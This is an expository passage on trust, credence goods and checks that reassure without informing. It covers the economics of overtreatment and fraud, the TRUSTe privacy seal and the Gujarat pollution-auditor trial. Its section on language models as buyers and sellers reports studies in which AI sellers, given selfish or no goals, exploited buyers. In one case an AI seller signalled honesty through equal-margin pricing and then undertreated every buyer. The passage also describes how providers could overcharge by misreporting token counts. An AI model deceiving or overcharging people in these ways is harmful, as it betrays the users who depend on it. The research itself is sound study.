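In this account, people trust an unverified system when they can explain to themselves and others why doing so is responsible. One badly timed event can reverse that trust, and even an official endorsement may do so. In a 1998 British survey by the biotechnology company Monsanto, respondents expressed high trust in genetically modified food. Trust fell sharply in a second round, when the survey mentioned that the government was satisfied the product was safe. Eyal and colleagues think the question reminded people of the government, whose reputation had suffered badly over "mad cow" disease.

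Esposito agrees people have to trust others all the time, but thinks modern societies make trust harder. Information about risks draws attention to how much could go wrong, and to decisions that somebody could have made differently. People also tolerate a risk better when they choose it than when others impose it on them, which is why reckless driving bothers the passenger more than the driver. The result is a "distrustful trust", in which a person "cannot not trust but does not really trust".

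Wynne's farmers were in much the same position, but Wynne and Esposito would explain it differently. Wynne blamed how particular institutions had behaved. Esposito expects trust to become scarcer as awareness of risk grows, however competent or open the decision-makers are. If that is right, a thorough and favourable safety report could make people more nervous, because they might never have thought about the dangers it rules out.

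### Which disputes evidence could settle

Wynne's disagreement with Giddens can be tested. Researchers could offer some users of a system, chosen at random, an equally good alternative at the same price and see who leaves. If many users who had never complained leave, they had used the system partly because they depended on it. Historical comparisons are rarely this clean. When railways gave western travellers an alternative to steamboats in the 1850s, trains had other advantages, so a passenger who switched had not necessarily distrusted the boats.

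A clinic could test the power of facework by keeping its treatment the same and varying how staff present it. Giddens's theory would gain support if patients followed the advice more often when staff were warm and assured. A harder test would also tell some patients the treatment's success rate, to see whether this influences them more than the staff's manner.

Testing Esposito's claim would require an experiment in which some users receive a favourable safety report, some an unfavourable one and some none. If even the favourable report lowered trust, that would strongly support the claim. The Monsanto survey seems to show this, but it can't separate the effect of the information from that of mentioning an unpopular government.

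Testing Luhmann's idea that people watch symptoms and ignore facts would require measuring the same people's trust repeatedly. Researchers could compare how it changed when a system slowly got worse with how it changed after a scandal that did not affect the system's quality. They could test Zucker's history by checking whether American towns with many newcomers adopted licensing and insurance sooner than settled towns of similar size and wealth.

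Some of the disputes are about words. Möllering holds that all trust ultimately requires a leap of faith. Eyal and colleagues reply that the patients they studied were looking for something solid to hold on to, and that only a theorist with unlimited time would call the result a leap. In *Practice(s) of Trusting*, Möllering (2024) objects that they have avoided saying what trusting is about. Luhmann admitted that one could describe a visit to the doctor either as unavoidable confidence in medicine or as a risky choice. *The Indeterminacy of Trust* (Eyal, Au and Capotescu, 2024) suggests letting the patient decide which description applies. No experiment could show which is correct, because the patient goes to the same doctor and takes the same tablets either way.

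## Economists study services that buyers cannot judge, 1973–2026

A patient may not know whether he needs a tablet, or be able to tell afterwards whether it helped. Sociologists have mostly asked why he trusts the doctor who prescribes it. Economists ask what the doctor would do if she cared only about money, what the patient would do if he knew that, and which rules would leave both better off. Their predictions are exact enough to test in a laboratory, and since 2025 researchers have also tested them on AI models.

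### What Darby and Karni added

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when buyers learn about the goods' quality. Petrol is an ordinary good, because everyone already knows what it does. Clothes are **search goods**, which shoppers can inspect before paying. Wine is an **experience good**, because people judge it by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni added **credence goods**, whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after using them. The usual examples are car repairs, surgery and taxi rides in a strange city.

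Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, identify two elements of Darby and Karni's 1973 argument. The customer lacks the expertise to know what service he needs, and the firm that diagnoses the problem also sells the repair, because doing both together is cheaper. A mechanic who has taken an engine apart to find the fault can fix it while it is open, but she also profits from the repairs she recommends. Darby and Karni argued that sellers in such a market would keep prescribing more than customers need, even when they had to compete.

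Economists also use the term "credence goods" for products such as organic food. A shopper knows she wants organic eggs but can't tell by taste whether she got them. Patent medicines were credence goods in both senses, since buyers often knew neither what they needed nor what was in the bottle.

### Three ways to cheat a car owner

Suppose a car keeps stalling, and the cause is either a loose cable or a worn-out fuel pump. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, distinguish three things a dishonest mechanic might do:

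- **Undertreatment** is giving a repair that is too small for the problem. The mechanic tightens the cable when the pump has failed, and the car still stalls.
- **Overtreatment** is giving a bigger repair than the problem needs. She replaces a good pump when the cable was loose.
- **Overcharging** is billing for work that she did not do. She tightens the cable and charges for a new pump.

The owner notices undertreatment because the car still doesn't work. After overtreatment or overcharging, the car works, so he sees no more reason to complain than a customer who really needed a new pump.

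Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin with the folk advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. This would stop her from overcharging by billing for a pump she never fitted. It would stop her from overtreating by replacing a good pump only if the owner could tell that the old one still worked. If she doesn't have to return the old part, a dishonest mechanic would rather overcharge than overtreat, because she can bill for a new pump without buying one.

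There is some evidence that experts exploit customers' ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may be healthier, so this comparison is only suggestive. Chiu and Karni describe a field experiment in Athens that provides stronger evidence. Taxi drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city.

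Economists disagree about whether competition can eliminate fraud by sellers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that it can if customers are all alike, if a second diagnosis elsewhere costs too much, and if the customer can either see which repair he got or hold the seller to fixing the problem. Chiu and Karni model two repair shops that charge the same fixed price per hour, and find that some fraud always remains. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about prices. A shop that charges by the hour and would otherwise stand idle earns more from every needless hour, but sellers who price each repair separately can choose prices that remove the incentive to cheat.

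### The model in numbers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a standard version of the model with four buyers and four sellers. Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be large or small, and he doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to him. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs her 2 and solves only a small problem. Sellers post a price for each treatment, in whole numbers. Each buyer then chooses a seller or stays out of the market, which pays him 1.6. A seller with no customers earns nothing. Diagnosis is free and always correct, and the two sides never meet again.

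Suppose first that there are no rules. Once a buyer has committed himself, the seller earns most by giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price, P, whatever is wrong. The buyer expects this. Half the time he has a small problem and gets 10 − P, and half the time he has a large one and gets nothing for his money:

Buyer's average = ½ × (10 − P) + ½ × (0 − P) = 5 − P

He buys only if 5 − P is at least 1.6, so P can't be more than 3.4. Prices are whole numbers, so he will pay at most 3. The seller's cost is 2, so 3 is also the lowest price at which she makes a profit. The price is therefore 3, and the seller earns 1. The buyer earns 7 when he is lucky and −3 when he is not, which averages to 2.

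Honest treatment at a price of 5 would be better for the buyer and no worse for the seller. Her average cost would be 4, so she would still earn 1, and the buyer would gain 5. But a dishonest seller could post the same price, give everyone the cheap treatment and earn 3 per customer. Buyers can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, so nobody pays 5.

Treatment is **verifiable** if the buyer can see which treatment he received and pays the price for that one. He still can't verify the seller's diagnosis, because he doesn't know which treatment he needed. In that case, the seller will favour whichever treatment has the higher profit margin. If the margins are equal, she gains nothing by lying, and the model assumes that she is then honest. The lowest whole-number prices with equal, positive margins are 3 and 7, which earn her 1 either way. The buyer pays 5 on average and always has his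 problem solved, so he earns 10 − 5 = 5. A rival who made more on the expensive treatment would give it to everyone, and at a price of 7 her customers would earn only 3. Customers of a rival who made more on the cheap treatment would earn at most 2, so buyers who understand these incentives look for equal margins.

Finally, suppose that sellers are **liable**, meaning that they must solve the problem, although buyers can't see how. A seller charges everyone the higher price. She also gives each buyer the right treatment, because an unnecessary expensive one would cost her more. Her average cost is (6 + 2) ÷ 2 = 4, so competition pushes the higher price down to 5. She overcharges every buyer with a small problem, but buyers earn 10 − 5 = 5 on average, as much as under honest billing.

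These results match Erlei's predictions:

| | Price | Treatment | Buyer earns | Seller earns | Total for the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3 | Always cheap | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiable treatment | 3 or 7 | Correct | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liable sellers | 5 | Correct | 5 | 1 | 24 |

Buyers in the market without rules reasonably rely on sellers whom they fully expect to cheat, because the low price makes up for the risk. However, the market produces only half of what it could. Sociologists who see people using an unverified system might infer trust or dependence, but a low enough price can produce the same behaviour.

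### What 936 students did

Dulleck and colleagues tested this model with 936 undergraduates, who played for money in groups of four buyers and four sellers over 16 rounds. The values and costs were the same as above, except that sellers who did no business also received 1.6. In the basic version, a computer paired each buyer with one seller at random. Theory predicts no trade in this version without rules, because a buyer would pay at most 3, and the seller's profit of 1 would be less than the 1.6 she would get by staying out.

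| | No rules | Verifiable | Liable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade predicted | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trade observed | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Large problems given the cheap treatment | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Buyers' average earnings | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

People traded less than theory predicts, except where it predicts no trade and some people traded anyway. When there were no rules and buyers could choose among four sellers, theory predicted almost 100% trade, but Dulleck and colleagues observed 73%.

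The extra trade did not benefit buyers. Without liability they earned about 1 on average, and they would have earned 1.6 by refusing every offer. They had some reason to buy, because more than a quarter of sellers in the market without rules gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. But a similar share gave the cheap treatment every time, and buyers could not tell the two groups apart in advance.

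Buyers also learned slowly. In the markets without liability, 57% of buyers whose problem had just been solved bought again in the next round, compared with 32% of those a seller had just undertreated. But dishonest sellers also had many satisfied customers, because half of all problems were small and buyers with small problems were satisfied whether or not the seller was honest.

In these one-to-one markets, only about 4% of price pairs had the equal margins that, in theory, make verifiability work. The most common pair was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because a buyer and an honest seller gain equally, 4 each when the problem is small and 2 each when it is large. But they also let the seller earn 4 instead of 2 by selling the cheap treatment to a buyer with a large problem.

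Some sellers were dishonest even when both treatments earned them the same margin. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 from either treatment, while a buyer with a small problem earns 6 if she is honest and 2 if she gives him the expensive treatment. Sellers gave the needless treatment in 38% of such cases. The fact that too few sellers chose equal margins therefore can't fully explain why verifiability failed. Dulleck and colleagues attribute both the choice of prices and the needless treatments to sellers' concern for how the gains were divided. Some sellers apparently preferred that the buyer earn no more than they did.

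Competition made verifiability somewhat more useful. When buyers could choose among sellers, verifiability raised the share of possible gains achieved from 13% to 34%, but liability raised it to 92%. Competition alone cut prices and increased trade without making sellers more honest. It may have a different effect on real garages. Rasch and Waibel (2015) analysed the German automobile association's checks of garages in the country and found less overcharging where competition was stronger and more among garages in financial trouble.

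In some sessions buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, which allowed sellers to build reputations. Without rules, this raised trade from 45% to 63%, but sellers undertreated just as often, and buyers' average earnings did not improve. Buyers knew only their own history with each seller, and pooled reviews might have worked better.

The experiment probably overstates how well liability works, because sellers in the laboratory could not leave a problem unsolved. Outside the laboratory, a court would have to establish that the treatment had failed and that the seller was to blame. Dulleck and colleagues give the example of pain, which a patient can feel but can't easily prove. Shoe-shop customers harmed by X-rays would have faced a similar obstacle. Real experts are also unsure of their diagnoses, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order more treatment than the patient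 needs.

### Language models as buyers and sellers

Erlei ran a single round of the same market with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In the first version, the model played all eight parts, in 40 simulated markets for each combination of rules and instructions. Without liability, no AI buyer approached an AI seller, even when treatment was verifiable, but with liability every buyer did.

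The AI buyers were usually right to stay away. Sellers with no stated goal, and sellers told to maximise their own earnings, cheated whenever the rules allowed it, and their prices were too high to justify the risk. Sellers told to care only about fairness, or only about the two sides' total earnings, were mostly honest even without rules. But buyers couldn't see these instructions, so they refused those sellers too and missed the honest deals.

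Erlei also recruited Americans online, and about two-thirds of the human buyers approached a human seller even without rules. They earned 1.85 on average, slightly more than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out, because most sellers were honest.

Other participants knew that their sellers were AI models acting for a human owner, but not that the models had instructions to maximise the owner's earnings. Without rules, between 44% and 50% of buyers approached a model, depending on what data it had received. They were more cautious than with human sellers, but still not cautious enough. Buyers' average earnings, including those of buyers who stayed out, ranged from −0.2 to 0.9. With liability, buyers approached human and AI sellers equally often.

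One version of the AI seller had 300 records of human buyers' choices in its instructions. When treatment was verifiable, it set prices of 4 and 8, which have equal margins, and attracted 67% of buyers, about the same share as human sellers. It then gave every buyer the cheap treatment, although it gained nothing by doing so. Among human sellers, equal margins had been a reasonable signal that a seller had no motive to cheat, and honest treatment usually followed.

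In the last experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the model, and a large majority did. Each seller took part in six markets, and in three of them could also choose the model's goal. The most popular choices were the seller's own earnings and the total earnings of both sides, while about a fifth chose fairness. Without rules, telling buyers which goal each seller had chosen raised the share who bought from 66% to 80% and their average earnings from 1.7 to 2.9. The share of sellers choosing a self-interested model fell from 53% to 11%. When every model was self-interested, disclosure appropriately reduced the share who bought, from 70% to 56%.

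Every disclosure in the experiment was true, because Erlei controlled what buyers saw. In an ordinary market, a selfish seller would also announce a generous goal, and Erlei accepts that buyers would disregard such statements unless a regulator enforced them. Even a true statement of the goal might not be enough. In the AI-only markets with verifiable treatment, models instructed to be fair still undertreated about half of the large problems. A buyer would need evidence of how the model behaves under that instruction, which only testing can provide.

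*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the AI-only markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Liability again brought every buyer into a one-round market. Without liability, most markets failed, with two exceptions. Buyers flocked to sellers whose goal was the highest total earnings, because those sellers priced so low that they lost money. When treatment was verifiable, buyers also accepted offers from sellers with no stated goal, and those sellers cheated them.

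Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers came in, but the cheating continued. Buyers seemed to look at how high prices were and ignore what the margins implied about sellers' motives. In one version, self-interested sellers charged about 4.1 on average and gave the cheap treatment for every large problem. A buyer could then expect about 5 − 4.1 = 0.9 by the formula for a market without rules, well below the 1.6 for staying out. Letting buyers recognise individual sellers had no consistent effect.

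Erlei and Meub compare these sellers with the 2011 students. With competition but no rules or reputation, the students undertreated 73% of large problems. GPT-5.1 undertreated practically all of them with no stated goal or a selfish one, but only 2% when its goal was fairness and 6% when it was total earnings. A line of instructions that buyers would never see could therefore determine whether the seller undertreated most large problems.

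These experiments covered two models, both now superseded, which were instructed to find a strategy for a game. A chatbot answering a medical question has no treatment costs to save and receives no payment, but the company behind it has costs and revenues, and writes it instructions that users normally don't see.

### Charging by the token

Providers of language models could bill their customers fraudulently. These models produce text in **tokens**, such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Businesses that use a model over the internet usually pay a fixed price per token, and the provider counts the tokens.

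Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much, which is overcharging in the same sense as billing for a fuel pump that was never installed. The customer receives the word he wanted but cannot prove that the model produced it as two tokens.

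Competition could make overcharging worse, because a dishonest provider could advertise half the usual price per token, report twice as many tokens as it used, and win customers from honest rivals while earning as much per answer as they do.

If providers had to disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, customers could challenge implausible splits, but providers could still inflate the count with plausible ones. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case, but a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one. Their simple program splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is still plausible, and reports the true count if it isn't. On 600 real users' prompts, with a small model set to give unusually varied answers, it inflated the count by up to 11.2%. Under settings that excluded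 more of the unlikely tokens, the gain fell to 1.8% or 0.28%.

Their remedy is to charge by the character. "Damascus" has eight letters however a provider divides it into tokens, and a customer can count them. They prove that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only those based on characters remove the incentive to misreport the division. A provider's profit would then vary from answer to answer, because some text needs more tokens per character, but the provider could set the price to keep the same average margin.

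Artola Velasco and colleagues show that providers have the opportunity and motive to cheat in this way, but give no evidence that any provider has done so. Charging by the character would not prevent other kinds of cheating. A provider could run a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, which resembles undertreatment, or have the model write a longer answer than the question needs, which resembles overtreatment.

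### Which AI answers are credence goods

Whether an AI answer is a credence good depends on what the user can check. A diagnosis usually is one. If a chatbot tells a user that a rash is harmless, the rash may clear up within a week, but many rashes clear up without treatment, including some that a doctor would have treated. If a chatbot recommends an unnecessary scan and the scan finds nothing, the user may feel grateful for the caution.

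A legal opinion can go untested for longer. A tenant who asks a chatbot whether a clause in her lease is enforceable will learn the answer only if the dispute goes to court. Even then, if she loses, the reason might be a bad opinion, a bad lawyer or an unusual judge. She can check whether the cases the chatbot cites exist, so that part of the answer is not a credence good, but judging whether they are the right cases to rely on takes legal training.

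Code is different when the user can test it. If she asks for a program that sorts invoices by date, she can give it a hundred invoices whose correct order she knows and check the result. She can do this before relying on the program and repeat it whenever the model or the code changes. This makes the code an experience good, or even a search good if she tests it before paying.

That holds only for what the tests cover. The invoice program might pass all hundred tests and still expose customers' data, and a user who can't read code would not find this out by sorting invoices. The program's security therefore remains a credence good for her, even though its sorting does not.

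The category also describes what the buyer can judge, and someone else may be able to judge more. A single patient can't tell whether a chatbot gave him the right dose, but researchers with many cases and known correct answers can measure how often it does, as they did for patients with poor kidney function.

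## Audits and trust seals, 1977–2014: when checking reassures without informing

When buyers can't judge a service themselves, an auditor, a licence or a seal can reassure them that somebody else has. From the 1970s, organisational scholars tried to explain how a check can keep reassuring people after it has stopped informing them. Other researchers later tested the idea by re-checking websites and factories that had already passed.

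### How a check loses its content

Schools, hospitals and large companies tend to have similar departments, rules and procedures. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations often adopt these because outsiders regard them as proper, rather than to make the work more efficient, which is the usual explanation. A company with a safety department and No Smoking signs can defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone obeys the signs. Looking responsible also helps it get loans, insurance and public support.

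The official arrangements may then have little to do with the daily work, a gap that Meyer and Rowan called **decoupling**. A thorough inspection would expose the gap, so managers prefer inspections that are mostly ceremony. Hospitals, for example, record that they have treated patients and try to ignore figures on how many they cured. Accrediting bodies and government agencies cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because this is easier and more predictable than finding out what goes on inside.

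Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. A customer can inspect a car, but it is much harder to show that a school taught a pupil badly. Credence goods are also hard to judge, so the theory implies that checks will be least informative where buyers most need them. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud, and thought people who assume their colleagues act in good faith may do their best work. They supported the theory with examples and suggested ways to test it, but did not measure how common decoupling was.

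Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, started from the problem of relying on strangers. An investor can't examine a company's books, so she relies on an auditor. But she can't judge the auditor either, because she lacks the auditor's expertise and access. If a professional body supervises auditors, she has to rely on that body in the same way. Shapiro concluded that the people who guard against abuses of trust must ultimately be trusted themselves.

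Insurers had good reason to inspect boilers carefully, but customers still have to trust an insurer to pay. Shapiro described stock swindlers who promised investors insurance from a company with a name like "Fidelity Fiduciary Guaranteed Trust Insurance, Inc." The insurer had no assets, and the swindlers often ran it themselves.

An accounting firm that gets half its revenue from one client also has a financial reason not to give it a bad report, because the client would probably leave. Shapiro noticed that some swindlers try to get inspected or licensed because a pass makes their product easier to sell, and they hope for an incompetent or corrupt checker.

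Shapiro conceded that this was a broad sketch and did not explain why people with so many chances to abuse trust so rarely take them. Each guardian must also be trusted, so the chain of guardians has no logical end, but adding one may still be useful.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, examined how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can seldom observe good teaching or good care directly, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling quality. The organisation responds by producing records that auditors can check.

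Suppose a hospital requires its staff to answer every complaint within 20 days. An auditor checks the dated letters and finds that staff met the deadline 98% of the time. The auditor has verified that staff replied on time, but not that the treatment was any good, which is what patients care about. Nurses may also have spent time on letters that they would otherwise have spent on patients. Meyer and Rowan expected the paperwork to leave the work much as it was, whereas Power thought audits could also change the work, as staff concentrated on whatever the auditors counted.

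Power argued mainly from British examples, which can't show how many audits reassure without informing. Finding out requires measuring what was checked and comparing the result with what the checker reported.

### The TRUSTe seal

By the late 1990s many people were nervous about giving their personal details to websites. TRUSTe, a San Francisco organisation that began as a non-profit, let approved sites display a privacy seal, typically on the pages where visitors registered or paid. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

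Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, investigated whether sites with TRUSTe's seal deserved more trust than sites without it. One reason for doubt was that sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year, while TRUSTe earned nothing from applicants it refused. At first, TRUSTe had required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed. It relied heavily on sites' self-assessments and users' complaints, and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years.

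Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically, as an independent measure. The software typed a new email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program a site offered, using a separate virtual computer for each, and scanned for spyware, which secretly monitors the user. It checked for scams, excessive pop-up windows and links to bad sites as well. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

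The sample was about half a million of the most popular websites according to a large American internet provider. Edelman also tested a rival privacy seal, BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations.

| Popular websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
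| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnline privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the seal should have made a visitor slightly less confident in the site, so the seal was worse than one that carried no information. The site was still probably trustworthy, since about 95% of sites with the seal were.

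Something other than the seal might explain the difference. Edelman used a regression to control for a site's traffic and whether its address ended in .com or .org, and sites with the seal were still less likely to be trustworthy. Complexity might also matter, because a site with no sign-up form and nothing to download has fewer ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. When Edelman compared only sites that had forms or downloads, the estimated effect was about half as large as in the simple comparison but still statistically significant, so complexity seems to explain part of the difference but not all of it.

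### Why dubious sites wanted a seal

Edelman's explanation was **adverse selection**, which happens when an offer appeals most to the people it ought to keep out. For example, people who expect to be ill are the most eager to buy health insurance.

If a certifier is lax, its seal is worth most to the sites that most need to look honest. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year and each extra customer is worth $3. Shoppers already trust a well-known bookshop, so the seal would bring it only 1,000 more customers, worth $3,000, and it doesn't apply. An unknown site that plans to sell its customers' email addresses would gain 4,000 customers, worth $12,000, so it does apply. A strict certifier would reject the second site or stop it from selling addresses.

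Many respectable companies bought the seal anyway, including Microsoft and eBay, which displayed it prominently. TRUSTe's founding members had wanted private certification partly to avoid regulation by the FTC. The good reputations of companies like Microsoft and eBay probably made the seal more useful to dubious sites, since visitors had learned to associate it with companies they trusted.

A worthless seal should eventually lose its appeal, because visitors would learn to ignore it and sites would stop paying. Edelman suggested that some visitors learn slowly, judging a seal by the sites that carried it years earlier, while others never learn. If so, a certifier could begin with good sites and gradually let in worse ones. Old copies of TRUSTe's membership list fit that pattern. SiteAdvisor's data showed none of the 28 members in January 1998 to be untrustworthy, but 1.8% of the 1,467 members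 in January 2000 and 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. (These lists include less popular sites, so the percentages are not comparable with the 5.4% in the main sample.)

Edelman had no record of sites' past behavior, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. Dishonest sites that closed early may be missing from the data, so the first lists may have contained more dishonest sites than the data show.

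BBBOnline did better, perhaps because it investigated applicants more thoroughly. A site had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on privacy. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate of 2.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. BBBOnline's approach was also slow. It reported only 631 certificates in total, had a backlog, and later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

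### TRUSTe's reply and the FTC case

Edelman published an early version of the study in September 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) responded within days. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy, and said that the tool sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy.

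TRUSTe was right that SiteAdvisor measured something different. A site could send a customer hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so long as its privacy policy allowed this. In one test, an email address given to Maxmoolah, a certified site that offered "free" gifts, received 485 emails in a week. TRUSTe had checked, roughly, that the site did what its policy said, but many visitors probably took the seal as support for the broader claim that the site was safe to deal with. TRUSTe told people they could be confident in certified sites' compliance, but its terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

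Edelman had named four certified sites as especially bad. TRUSTe replied that two of them, including Maxmoolah, had left the programme, and that a third, FunWebProducts, had never belonged and was on the membership list because of a database error. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answered that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for at least 13 months, and that the list also included six sites nearly identical to FunWebProducts. Errors in the list could have distorted the study, but if FunWebProducts and the six similar sites were all in the sample and none had been certified, removing them would leave 43 untrustworthy sites out of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

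Edelman and TRUSTe also disagreed about enforcement. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had reported on 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public expulsion of Gratis Internet, a company that sold the personal details of 7.2 million users. Both agreed that TRUSTe had certified Gratis. In a comment below TRUSTe's reply, Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe, described its role as persuading companies to improve and added that some had left the programme "because Ben [Edelman] pointed out" their behaviour.

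Eight years later, the FTC accused TRUSTe of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe said on its website that it re-examined every certified company each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008 but let its clients keep describing it as a non-profit. The agency said that "seals and certifications are persuasive to consumers" (Bailey, 2014, *Feds say Web privacy firm deceived consumers*).

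TRUSTe settled the case for $200,000, less than $200 for each review it had allegedly missed. The final order (FTC, 2015) barred it from misrepresenting how it certified sites. The order also required TRUSTe to report in detail every year on its approved scheme for children's websites and to keep full records for ten years. The case shows how little a visitor could learn from a seal, which looked the same whether or not anyone had reviewed the site that year. Because the case concerned missed reviews, it doesn't confirm Edelman's figures.

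### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Edelman could compare certified and uncertified sites, but he couldn't change how TRUSTe worked and observe the effect. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues could test such a change to pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. Private auditors visited each factory three times a year, measured the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board.

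Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, under rules that looked strict. The Board could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

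The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a reformed system, and the rest kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
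- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of factories as within the legal limit for soot and other fine particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without standing out.

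| Particle readings just under the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors had made up figures. If factories had aimed to finish just under the limit, the repeat readings would have clustered there too.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported fewer factories as compliant under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come merely from attracting more honest auditors. The 39% in the table suggests that some false reporting remained.

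About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the factories again. Factories under the reformed system emitted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less (a unit based on how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories under the old system strongly influenced that average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they had reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

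Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the Board punished offenders, which gave the dirtiest factories the most reason to clean up once audits were honest. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

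The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. But reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Towards the end of the trial, auditors who had recently had a reading repeated were also more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they thought their readings there might be repeated too.

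### What made a check informative

Payment by the inspected party can't fully explain why some checks reassure without informing, although it is the most obvious possible cause. TRUSTe and BBBOnline both charged the sites they certified, with similar maximum fees, but their results differed, though BBBOnline may just have been lucky. In Gujarat, the amount paid also mattered, because the usual fee did not cover the cost of an honest audit. Raising the fee alone would probably have achieved little. Duflo and colleagues expected unmonitored auditors to keep the extra money or return it to their clients.

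Letting companies choose their own checkers may do more harm than having them pay for the checks. A factory that can dismiss its auditor will tend to end up with a lenient one, and auditors who know this have a reason to become known for leniency. Websites had a similar choice, and far more of them signed up with TRUSTe than with its stricter rival. After 1852, American steamboat owners still paid for inspection, but an owner whose boat failed could not simply try another local board.

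Counting the failures a checker reports is a useful test of the checker only if one knows roughly how many there should be. TRUSTe rejected 12% of applicants, which could be too many or far too few, depending on who applied. In Gujarat, ordinary auditors failed 7% of factories on particle pollution, which was clearly too few because about 59% should have failed.

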